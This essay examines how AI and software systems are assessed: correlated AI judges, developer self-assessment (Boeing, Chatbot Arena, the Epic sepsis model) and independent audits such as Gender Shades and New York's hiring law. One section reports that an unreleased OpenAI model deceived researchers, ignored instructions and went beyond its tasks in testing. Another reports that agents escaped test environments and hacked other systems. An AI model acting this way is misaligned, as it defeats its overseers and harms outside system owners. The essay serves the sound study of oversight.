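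*Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) says interest in the method has revived because AI has made extra versions cheap to produce. Versions written by one model will probably share more faults than those 27 programs did.

AI judges show a similar pattern. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts k judges with average correlation r into an equivalent number of independent ones:

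k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For the nine judges, this gives the equivalent of about 2.2 independent judges, and at the same correlation no number of judges would be worth more than 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong in 9.1% of cases. Some of these errors are debatable, because the sentences were often ambiguous and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. But on another set of tasks, which did have definite answers, the panel was worth only 2.0 independent judges. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies.

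Checking with a different type of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically to make decisions, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

### Who assesses the assessor

People who need an AI judge because they can't assess a system themselves also need a reason to believe the judge. A second AI could assess the judge, but then they would need a reason to believe the second one. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan that explicitly includes such a chain, with each generation of AI helping to assess the next. If each assessment has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that ten in a row are all right is about 60%.

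Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors to be hard to find even if no system is trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. Evidence can also look stronger than it is. Ten studies might each suggest that a new model is safe, but if they all rest on the same mistaken assumption, they can all be wrong.

The best reply is that the chain of checkers can end with one that people can test. A laboratory can test a thermometer in melting ice, so it does not need an endless series of thermometers to check one another. People can test Lean's kernel, which checks mathematical proofs, because it is far simpler than the systems that write them. The essay on OpenAI's approach argues that an AI research assistant could also be narrow, with no internet connection or lasting memory, and better than people in only a few fields.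 A judge that decides only whether a letter gives a reason is even narrower, and an official can check a few hundred of its verdicts in a day or two.

Testing an AI judge requires cases with known answers. By the rule of three, the judge would have to catch all of about 300 planted faults to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of faults like those. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each judge against correct answers separately for each model it assesses, because the judge may share more errors with one model than with another.

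This takes a lot of human work, and AI can save only part of it. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if the judge is no more capable than the model it assesses, no statistical correction can reduce the number of correct answers needed by more than half. This limit applies to a developer assessing the strongest model in existence, unless the judge has some advantage such as an answer key.

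Comparing judges' answers can reveal some problems even when the correct answers are unknown. If two judges disagree on 30% of yes-or-no cases, at least one of them must be wrong on 15% or more of the cases. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) develops this kind of reasoning to work out which error rates are logically consistent with the judges' answers. The method can't detect mistakes that the judges share, because their matching answers are also consistent with both being right.

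The reply to the regress works well where experts can settle the right answer. It is much weaker for questions such as whether a large body of experiments shows that a frontier model has no hidden aims, because experts disagree about how to weigh the evidence and there are few known answers to test a judge on. Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on questions that normally require a specialist. Non-specialists would try to answer them with AI help, and specialists would mark the results. Such experiments could show which methods of checking help people judge work beyond their own ability, but only for work that some human expert can still judge.

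## Why developers' assessments of their own systems go wrong

The vendor of the benefit screener has almost certainly tested it, and the official will probably see the vendor's results before any other evidence. If the brochure says the system is 95% accurate, that figure could mislead her even if nobody at the company has lied. The vendor earns more if the figure is high, which can affect what its staff look for and what they tell their managers. The vendor may have tested twenty versions and printed the best score. Its testers may have marked the system's answers against the same old case files its designers used to train it, so nobody noticed the errors in those files.

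Developers misjudge their own systems because of interest, selection and shared assumptions. These causes often occur together but need different remedies. An honest tester with nothing to gain would still report a misleading figure if she used the designers' faulty definition of fraud.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, delegates some of this work to manufacturers. At Boeing, it authorised some employees to check on its behalf that the company's designs met FAA requirements. Boeing was under heavy financial pressure to bring out the 737 MAX and compete with a new Airbus model, so it stood to gain if these checks went smoothly.

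The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their different position made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle of its nose to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one. The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. In October 2018, a sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019 after a similar fault. The two crashes killed 346 people.

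The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) draws on an 18-month investigation and about 600,000 pages of records. It cites a 2013 email about a plan to describe MCAS as part of another function, speed trim, to avoid stricter certification and extra pilot training. A Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA had agreed to the plan. In 2016 an authorised employee raised concerns inside Boeing about MCAS activating repeatedly and about faulty sensor data, both of which later contributed to the crashes. He did not tell the FAA about these concerns, and Boeing did not change the design enough to address them.

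Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and had found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test, and no rule required it to.

The 2013 email is the most direct evidence of self-interest, because it gives the motive for the description. The concerns raised in 2016 are more troubling, because a person whose job was to represent the FAA noticed the danger and told only his employer.

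Self-interest does not explain all of developers' mistakes about their own systems. Boeing's engineers seem to have assumed that pilots would cope with a malfunction, and an engineer with nothing to gain might have made the same assumption. American aviation also became much safer in the two decades before the crashes, while the FAA was delegating work to manufacturers. An investigation of one aircraft model that crashed can't show how often delegation fails.

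Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, but the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General reached similar conclusions in 2021. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that the arrangement at Boeing did not ensure that the authorised employees were independent enough. A regulator that relies on a developer's assessment may therefore not know what it has missed, even when everyone follows the procedure.

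### The best of 27 variants

A developer can also mislead people by choosing which accurate results to report. If it tested 20 versions of a system, each with a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 tests by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed. The developer could then truthfully advertise that version's result.

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks language models. Visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies test several variants privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on a leaderboard for images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard between January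 and March, and academic laboratories had none.

The bias arises because a variant's measured score is its true score plus some error, since only a limited number of people vote. Whoever picks the highest measured score tends to pick a variant that was lucky. For any number of variants above one,

expected score of the best variant > expected score of a single variant

even if all the variants are identical. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between the two copies. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a gap of 17 is ordinary luck. With errors of that size, the best of 27 identical variants would on average score about 20 points too high.

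When the variants differ in quality, part of the gain from picking the highest scorer is real. Two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and a company that releases the better version has done nothing wrong. But reporting the same score that was used to pick that version tends to overstate how good it is. Testing the chosen version again with new votes would remove this bias.

Nobody outside Meta and the website knows how much Meta gained, because the private scores are not public. The simulations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* don't establish the amount, since the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Many of its authors disclose that they work for Cohere, whose models compete on the same site. But anyone can check the arithmetic behind the argument about bias, so it does not depend on their honesty.

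Companies with more models on the site also received more of its visitors' questions, which they could use for training. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mixture that was 70% Arena data, its win rate on a closely related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little at other tasks. The researchers want the site to publish every score permanently and to limit how many variants a company can test at once, perhaps to three. An agency could similarly ask a vendor how many versions it tested and what each one scored.

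### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems, released a model to predict sepsis. The model scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 several times an hour.

Epic reported that the model's AUC, or area under the curve, was between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

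In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation, a test of the model on patients Epic had not chosen. Across 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, the model's AUC was 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%) at an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but only 12% of these involved sepsis, so doctors would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. The model did identify 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated in time, or 7% of sepsis cases.

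Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic used a large sample, 405,000 patient encounters, to develop and validate the model, and that Epic disputed the Michigan study. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap between Epic's results and the study's to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic counted a case as sepsis if the hospital billed it as sepsis, and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model could therefore score well by identifying patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis, and more testing with the same definition would not have exposed this. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the Michigan study, said Epic's definition of sepsis was imprecise and not clinically meaningful, though he did not call its analysis wrong.

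*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation on 77,582 stays at the same hospital. It measured the model's accuracy three times, each time counting only the scores produced by a certain point.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flags that were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All scores until the patient left | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
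| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the stays, so a flag raised before doctors began to act was about as informative as picking a patient at random. Some of the decline may instead be because doctors record less information early in a stay, which would make those predictions harder for any model.

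Epic's director of nursing offers a different kind of evidence in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. She says that the model found about 10% more patients with sepsis than a standard rule did, and that one hospital system, MetroHealth, had given antibiotics almost an hour faster in its emergency department. Both claims could be true, because an alert may make staff act faster even if they already suspect sepsis. But if a hospital bought the model to find cases its doctors would miss, Epic's reported accuracy did not measure how well the model would do that.

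Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, at least as good on the whole as Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. It fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when they counted only scores given before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. Some of the researchers who had criticised the first version confirmed Epic's claims about the second, which makes both results more credible.

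False alarms remain a problem. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

Outsiders can also make the same assumption as a developer. Many validation studies judge a sepsis model by the highest score it gives each patient. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the second version's AUC was 0.86 by this method, but 0.62 when each prediction was counted separately. The lower figure might matter more to a nurse who receives alerts all day.

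### What frontier developers publish

Developers of frontier AI often publish a safety report when they release a model, but readers can seldom tell whether interest, selection or shared assumptions have affected it. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the information developers publish rarely includes the precise conditions of a test, or shows whether the conclusions apply more widely or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. If a company withholds results, readers can't correct for selection, just as nobody can calculate how much Meta gained on Chatbot Arena.

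Outside testers only partly fill these gaps. Brundage and colleagues say that a developer who gives testers private information can substantially influence when they test, what they test and whether they publish, usually under a contract that the public can't read.

Some omissions are legitimate, and Brundage and colleagues accept that companies should keep many details confidential. Several of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI and might gain from more auditing. But anyone can check their complaint about missing test conditions by reading a few safety reports.

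The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scored AI companies out of 100 for how much they disclose. It does not assess whether their tests are good. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, probably partly because the index added new questions and companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. A company may also decide that a model needs no report, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model.

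### What developers can do that outsiders cannot

Developers still have advantages as assessors. They have the fullest access to the training data, the model's internals and the versions they abandoned, though they have only a limited understanding of what training has produced. They can also test a model before it is finished and, if they find a fault, retrain it the same day, whereas an outsider would have to persuade the developer to act.

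*Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, adds that companies' internal methods were more mature than those of outside assessors. It also reports a warning from BSA, a trade association for software companies, that companies would examine their systems less thoroughly if the law forced them to publish their internal assessments. BSA's members would prefer not to publish, but the argument is plausible, since people write more frankly when no competitor or lawyer will read the result. However, this means outsiders can't use the frankest assessments.

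NTIA still considers self-assessment unlikely to be enough, partly because companies may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would. It also notes that the effect of an internal assessment depends on how the company communicates the findings and how much its managers care. The Boeing employee's concerns in 2016 were accurate but did not lead to an adequate change in the design.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

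In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of results from its own tests. The model was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In the tests, it did not follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in tests of alignment, which measure whether a model acts as its developers intend.

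This decision is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can find serious faults and that its managers will sometimes act on them even when doing so hurts the company. The harm was limited because the company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision doesn't show how often faulty models pass the tests. OpenAI sets its own standard for passing, and outsiders can't see how close its released models came to failing.

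David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra supports that reply. Robinson had seen the process from the inside, but his is only one person's judgement. Outsiders can't easily decide between the two accounts because OpenAI holds most of the relevant evidence.

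A developer's tests can also cause harm. In December 2026 Reuters reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed cases in which AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Being able to cancel a release would not have prevented this, because the agents were still being tested. The companies deserve credit for disclosing the incidents, but the owners of the hacked systems presumably had no say in how the companies ran the tests.

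### How much a developer's verdict is worth

A developer's unfavourable report on its own system is usually more informative than a favourable one. Suppose a developer would report favourably on 99% of good systems and, through self-interest, selection or a shared mistake, on half of bad ones. If an official initially thinks a system is equally likely to be good or bad, a favourable report should make her about 66% sure that it is good, and an unfavourable report should make her 98% sure that it is bad.

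A self-assessment can be enough to justify holding a system back, and it is usually good evidence about how the developer built the system. A favourable self-assessment might justify a trial in which officials investigate every flag before acting, but it can't justify stopping people's payments.

A favourable report would be stronger evidence if the vendor published every test it ran, retested the chosen version on new claims and explained how it defined fraud. Those steps would greatly reduce the effect of selection and let others question the definition. The vendor's interest in a favourable result would still be a problem, because the official would have to take its word that it had published everything.

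## The argument for independent audit

An official who wants better evidence than the vendor's own report could ask for an independent audit, in which someone with no stake in the result assesses the system, or the organisation behind it, against stated claims or criteria. The case for making such audits compulsory usually runs like this:

1. The people who bear the risks of an AI system cannot assess it themselves.
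2. The developer's word is not enough for them to go on.
3. A report from an independent assessor is better evidence.
4. Such reports change what developers and deployers do.
5. So independent audit is worth requiring.

The conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because the premises leave out the cost of audits. Most people would agree that claimants can't assess software and that vendors are partial. It is less obvious that an outsider's report is better than a vendor's, or that anybody acts on it.

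### Who can check a system

Claimants and most officials cannot test a fraud detector, but some buyers can test the systems they buy. A bank, for example, can run a vendor's credit model on its own old loans and count the mistakes. The premise that people who bear the risk cannot test the system is therefore true of most decision subjects and many deployers.

Brundage and colleagues argue that developers can't solve the problem for frontier AI by publishing more. Many of the important details require expertise to interpret, and companies have good reasons to keep some confidential. For example, a full account of how a model's safeguards work could help people get around them. An auditor can study such details in private and publish only the conclusions.

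A developer's assurance that its system can be trusted is weak evidence, because the developer may want a good result, report only its best results, or make the same mistakes as the system's designers. Brundage and colleagues add that people in close-knit teams tend to keep their doubts to themselves and explain away warnings. An outside auditor has less reason to keep quiet or dismiss warnings.

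### How much a pass is worth

In an invented example, 80% of systems are safe. Developers who assess their own systems pass 95% of the safe ones and 60% of the unsafe ones. An independent assessor passes 90% of the safe ones and 20% of the unsafe ones. The benefit of independence in this example is that fewer unsafe systems pass.

| Out of 1,000 systems | Developers | Independent assessor |
| --- | --- | --- |
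| Safe systems passed (of 800) | 760 | 720 |
| Unsafe systems passed (of 200) | 120 | 40 |
| Share of passed systems that are safe | 86% | 95% |

The last row is calculated in the same way as the precision of the fraud flags. Before she sees any report, the official should be 80% sure that a system is safe. A pass from the developer should make her 86% sure, and a pass from the independent assessor 95% sure.

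The independent assessor wrongly fails 80 safe systems, twice as many as the developers do. Its pass is still better evidence of safety than theirs, but only because it is more willing to fail unsafe systems. If it passed 60% of those, as the developers do, its pass would be slightly weaker evidence than theirs.

Outsiders usually know less about a system than its developer does, which can cancel out the advantage of independence. An auditor who saw only a sales demonstration might pass 90% of safe systems and 70% of unsafe ones. A pass from that auditor should make the official only 84% sure that the system is safe, so she would do better to listen to the developer. An auditor who passes 90% of safe systems has to fail more than about 43% of unsafe ones for a pass to be stronger evidence than the developer's.

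This is a good reason to give auditors more access, but it doesn't show that outsiders' reports are worse in general. Finding a fault in a system can take much less knowledge than building the system. The Michigan researchers, for example, knew less than Epic about how its sepsis model worked, but they had the hospital records they needed to expose the model's faults.

The official can also use both reports. If the developer and the independent auditor both pass a system, and their mistakes are unrelated, she can be about 97% sure that it is safe. If the auditor misses only faults that the developer also misses, perhaps because it borrowed the developer's test cases, she can be about 95% sure, and the developer's pass adds nothing to the auditor's.

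### Gender Shades and its follow-up

Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, argues that audits only produce information and can't guarantee that anyone is held to account. For an audit to change anything, regulators, courts, buyers or campaigners have to understand its findings and act on them. How often they do is an empirical question. The best-known case in which they did is an audit of facial analysis software.

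In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that classify the person in a photograph as a man or a woman. In two standard collections of test photographs, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin, so a program could score well on either collection and still fail on darker faces. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a more balanced set from photographs of members of parliament in Africa and Europe. They needed no permission from the companies, because they used the programs as any customer could.

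In December 2017 they sent the results to Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese maker of Face++, and two months later they named the companies publicly. All three released new versions within seven months. In August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for a follow-up, *Actionable Auditing*, and added products from Amazon and Kairos.

| | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | The same, 2018 | Overall error, 2017 | The same, 2018 |
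| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon (not in first audit) | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos (not in first audit) | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 6.6% |

The audit probably caused much of this improvement, since IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced their updates. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, did about as badly in 2018 as the named companies had in 2017. That comparison is only suggestive, because it covers five companies and nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos earlier. The named companies might also have tuned their programs to this test. Raji and Buolamwini had not given them the photographs, but the published paper explained how to assemble the same set.

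IBM also published its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women, where the outsiders had found 16.97%. IBM counted only the answers its program was at least 99% confident in. Its figure was accurate on those terms, but customers who used all of the program's answers would have seen far more errors.

Naming several rivals at once probably helped, because each company knew that customers could compare it with the others. But the improvements were narrow. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) warns that companies may fix only the tasks that someone has publicly audited. In 2019 the standards agency NIST tested 189 programs on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. The programs wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, depending on the program.

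A company can also respond to an audit in a way that harms other people. To make its training data more diverse, IBM used Flickr photographs of people who had no chance to consent.

### New York's Local Law 144

New York City went further and made audits compulsory. Under Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and began to apply in July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools to choose among applicants must have an independent auditor test them for bias every year. The employer has to publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The main measure is

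impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool recommends 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.70. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that published a ratio of 0.70 would comply. The city relied on applicants to avoid biased tools and on employers to replace them.

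Few employers published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they knew of up to November 2024 and found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

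These numbers don't show that most employers broke the law. The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet these conditions. Two companies could use the same tool and only one would need an audit. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. *Null Compliance* is named for this situation, in which a missing audit may mean that an employer has broken the law or that it has nothing to audit.

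The published results looked very good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below that line. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit but did not publish it. An employer that publishes a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination, while the penalty for not publishing was at most $1,500 per violation per day. Although the researchers could not prove it, the published audits are probably a favourable selection, like the chatbot scores that companies chose from many private tests.

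The city did little to find out. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement "ineffective" after examining the law's first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

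*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells such audits, reports that the hotline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but this means little because it relied on complaints and received hardly any. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, but declined to look for violations without a complaint or to investigate why there were so few complaints.

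The law led some employers to stop using automated tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing it, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). One employer in the Cornell study used them everywhere except for jobs in New York. It is hard to say whether applicants gained, because the law doesn't require anyone to audit human recruiters for bias.

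Enforcement may improve. The department has had a new commissioner since early 2026, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff and has made algorithmic decisions a priority. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how automated tools affect employees.

The two cases suggest that audits change behaviour when somebody other than the audited company decides which companies are tested and whether the results are published. Buolamwini and Gebru made both decisions themselves, whereas employers in New York had a large say in them.

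### Immature standards

The New York rules specify what an audit must report, but according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), auditors decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. They can also leave out some of the historical data if they disclose the omission. Two competent auditors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same tool, and some people would rather wait for better standards before requiring audits.

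But an auditor can check what a developer says about its own system without waiting for a general standard. If a vendor says its screener is 95% accurate on claims from self-employed people, an auditor needs a sample of those claims and an agreed way of deciding which are fraudulent. Standards may also improve faster if auditors are at work, since regulators can compare auditors' methods and see which missed faults.

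This reply is good for benefit screeners and hiring tools, where most of the argument is about which error rates to measure. It is weaker for frontier AI. Researchers don't have a reliable method for deciding whether a model has hidden aims, so an auditor can't settle that question just by applying a known method more carefully. Brundage and colleagues say that auditing needs meaningful standards to audit against, and that the two highest of their four proposed levels of assurance are not yet feasible.

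### What audits cost

A large vendor can spread the cost of an audit over many customers. A $50,000 audit adds $250 per agency if the vendor serves 200 agencies, but $25,000 per agency if it serves two. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits will always cost something, and more for higher levels of assurance. They point out that a shared audit can also save money, because otherwise each buyer would investigate the system for itself.

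The earlier example gives a rough way to decide when an audit is worth its price. Compared with self-assessment, the independent assessor kept 80 more unsafe systems out of use for every 1,000 assessed, and held back 40 more safe ones. Let H be the harm done by an unsafe system in use, L the loss from holding back a safe one, and c the cost of an audit. The audit is worthwhile if

0.08 × H > 0.04 × L + c

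If L is $100,000 and c is $50,000, H has to be more than $675,000. H would easily exceed that for a benefit screener that could stop the rent money of thousands of honest households. It probably wouldn't for a program that sorts applications for a weekend job in a small shop, and the law should exempt that program or require something cheaper.

The formula depends on how much harm the system could do, not on the developer's size. Exempting every small firm would therefore be a mistake, since a company with ten employees might sell its screener to a national agency. Public money or a cheaper audit would be a better way to help small firms.

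### Secrets and security

Auditors may need to see code, training data or internal records that a company has good reason to protect. But companies already show confidential information to financial auditors, prospective buyers and the security specialists they hire to break into their networks. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI, such as letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The auditor can then publish a summary and give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

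A frontier model is harder to protect because a thief who copied its weights could run it anywhere, and the developer could not get it back. If ten audit firms each held a copy, and each copy had a 1% chance of being stolen each year, the chance of at least one theft in any given year would be almost 10%. But auditors should rarely need their own copies, since they can run their tests on the developer's computers. Testing there makes theft less likely but gives the developer more control over the audit.

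Secrecy already limits ordinary audits. Most New York employers rent their hiring tools from vendors, and *Null Compliance* notes that neither the employer nor its auditor can usually see the training data or how the tool works. The auditor can calculate an impact ratio from the results, but may be unable to explain a low one.

### False comfort

Making an audit cheaper can also make it misleading. For example, New York lets employers that use the same vendor's tool pool their data in one audit, which reduces the cost but can hide discrimination.

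Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. For warehouse work, a hiring tool recommends 60% of the men and 30% of the women, and for office work it does the reverse. It recommends 45% of each sex overall, so the impact ratio is 1.0, even though it is 0.5 within each job. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) makes this point about pymetrics, a tool that many employers use, and therefore measures selection rates separately for each position.

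The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* says Local Law 144 appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. It also warns that badly designed outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than the people their systems affect. For example, a company could answer a complaint by pointing to its audit, even if the auditor had never looked at the problem.

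In the invented example, an auditor who passed 90% of safe systems and 80% of unsafe ones would raise the official's confidence only from 80% to 82%. That does no harm if she knows how weak the audit is. But if she mistakes it for a strong one, she will believe that about one in 19 passed systems is unsafe, when the true figure is more than one in six. She might then stop checking flags that she would have checked without an audit.

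Defenders of audit reply that reports should state what the auditor tested and how sure the auditor is of the findings. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold, since an update to an AI system can make a conclusion about it misleading within days or weeks. These sensible rules would help a careful buyer more than a busy official who sees only the word "audited" on a brochure, so a weak audit can be worse than none. A regulator could reduce this danger by planting known faults in test systems and publishing how many each auditor finds.

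### Why require audits at all

A vendor with a good system has a reason to buy an audit even if no law requires one, because a pass would set it apart from its rivals. Once most good vendors did so, buyers could treat a missing audit as a bad sign, and even mediocre vendors would feel some pressure to get one. If this worked, there would be little need to make audits mandatory.

New York is an example of how independent audit can fail. *Null Compliance* lists seven possible reasons why an employer might have no audit on its website, and several are innocent, such as not using an automated hiring tool or still looking for an auditor. An applicant who found no audit had learned almost nothing. Brundage and colleagues add that when audits are voluntary, responsible developers pay for them while less careful competitors save the money and make similar claims.

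A legal duty solves both problems only if it is clear who has to comply. A rule that covered every tool that scores applicants would leave employers less room than New York's does to decide whether it applies to them. A benefits agency can act without legislation by refusing to buy any screening system without an independent audit and requiring in the contract that the auditor be free to publish a failing result.

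## What makes an audit independent and informative

Suppose the benefits agency's next contract requires an independent audit of the screening system. The vendor could hire an auditor known for leniency, pay it well, limit it to last year's claims, and reserve the right to edit the report. The vendor could still call the audit independent because the auditor is a separate company. To judge the report, the official would need to know who chose the auditor, who paid it, who decided what it examined, who controlled publication, and what other business the two companies do together. She would also need to know how much the auditor could see, because even an auditor with no stake in the result can miss a fault if it isn't shown the evidence.

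### How auditors lose independence

An auditor can be independent in some of these ways and not in others. Buolamwini and Gebru decided for themselves which facial analysis programs to test and what to publish, but Gebru was working for Microsoft's research arm when the paper came out, and Microsoft's program had the lowest error rates of the three. Her tie to Microsoft matters little because anyone could repeat the test, and the follow-up study repeated it. Such a tie would matter more in an audit based on confidential records.

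Who chooses the auditor matters even if every auditor is honest. In the earlier example, an independent assessor passed 90% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones, so its pass made the official 95% sure that a system was safe. Suppose the vendor quietly hires three such auditors and shows her only the best report. If their mistakes are unrelated, an unsafe system has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of getting at least one pass, so the pass she sees should make her only 89% sure. If the agency picked the auditor and received the report directly, a pass would again make her 95% sure.

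An auditor who is paid by a client and wants next year's contract has a reason to interpret doubtful results favorably, and other business with that client can be worth more than the audit fee. In 2000, a year before the energy company Enron collapsed, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing it and $27 million for other work there. Credit-rating agencies took fees from the issuers of mortgage securities and gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

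Capture occurs when an assessor comes to share or serve the interests of the party assessed. It can happen without a bribe. An auditor who spends two years in the vendor's offices, likes its engineers and hopes to work there may gradually find their explanations more convincing.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to have an annual environmental audit. For the plants in this experiment, a private firm visits in three seasons of the year and measures pollutants in the plant's air and water. The plants chose and paid their auditors, though a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed inaccurate reports. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Many auditors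 were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

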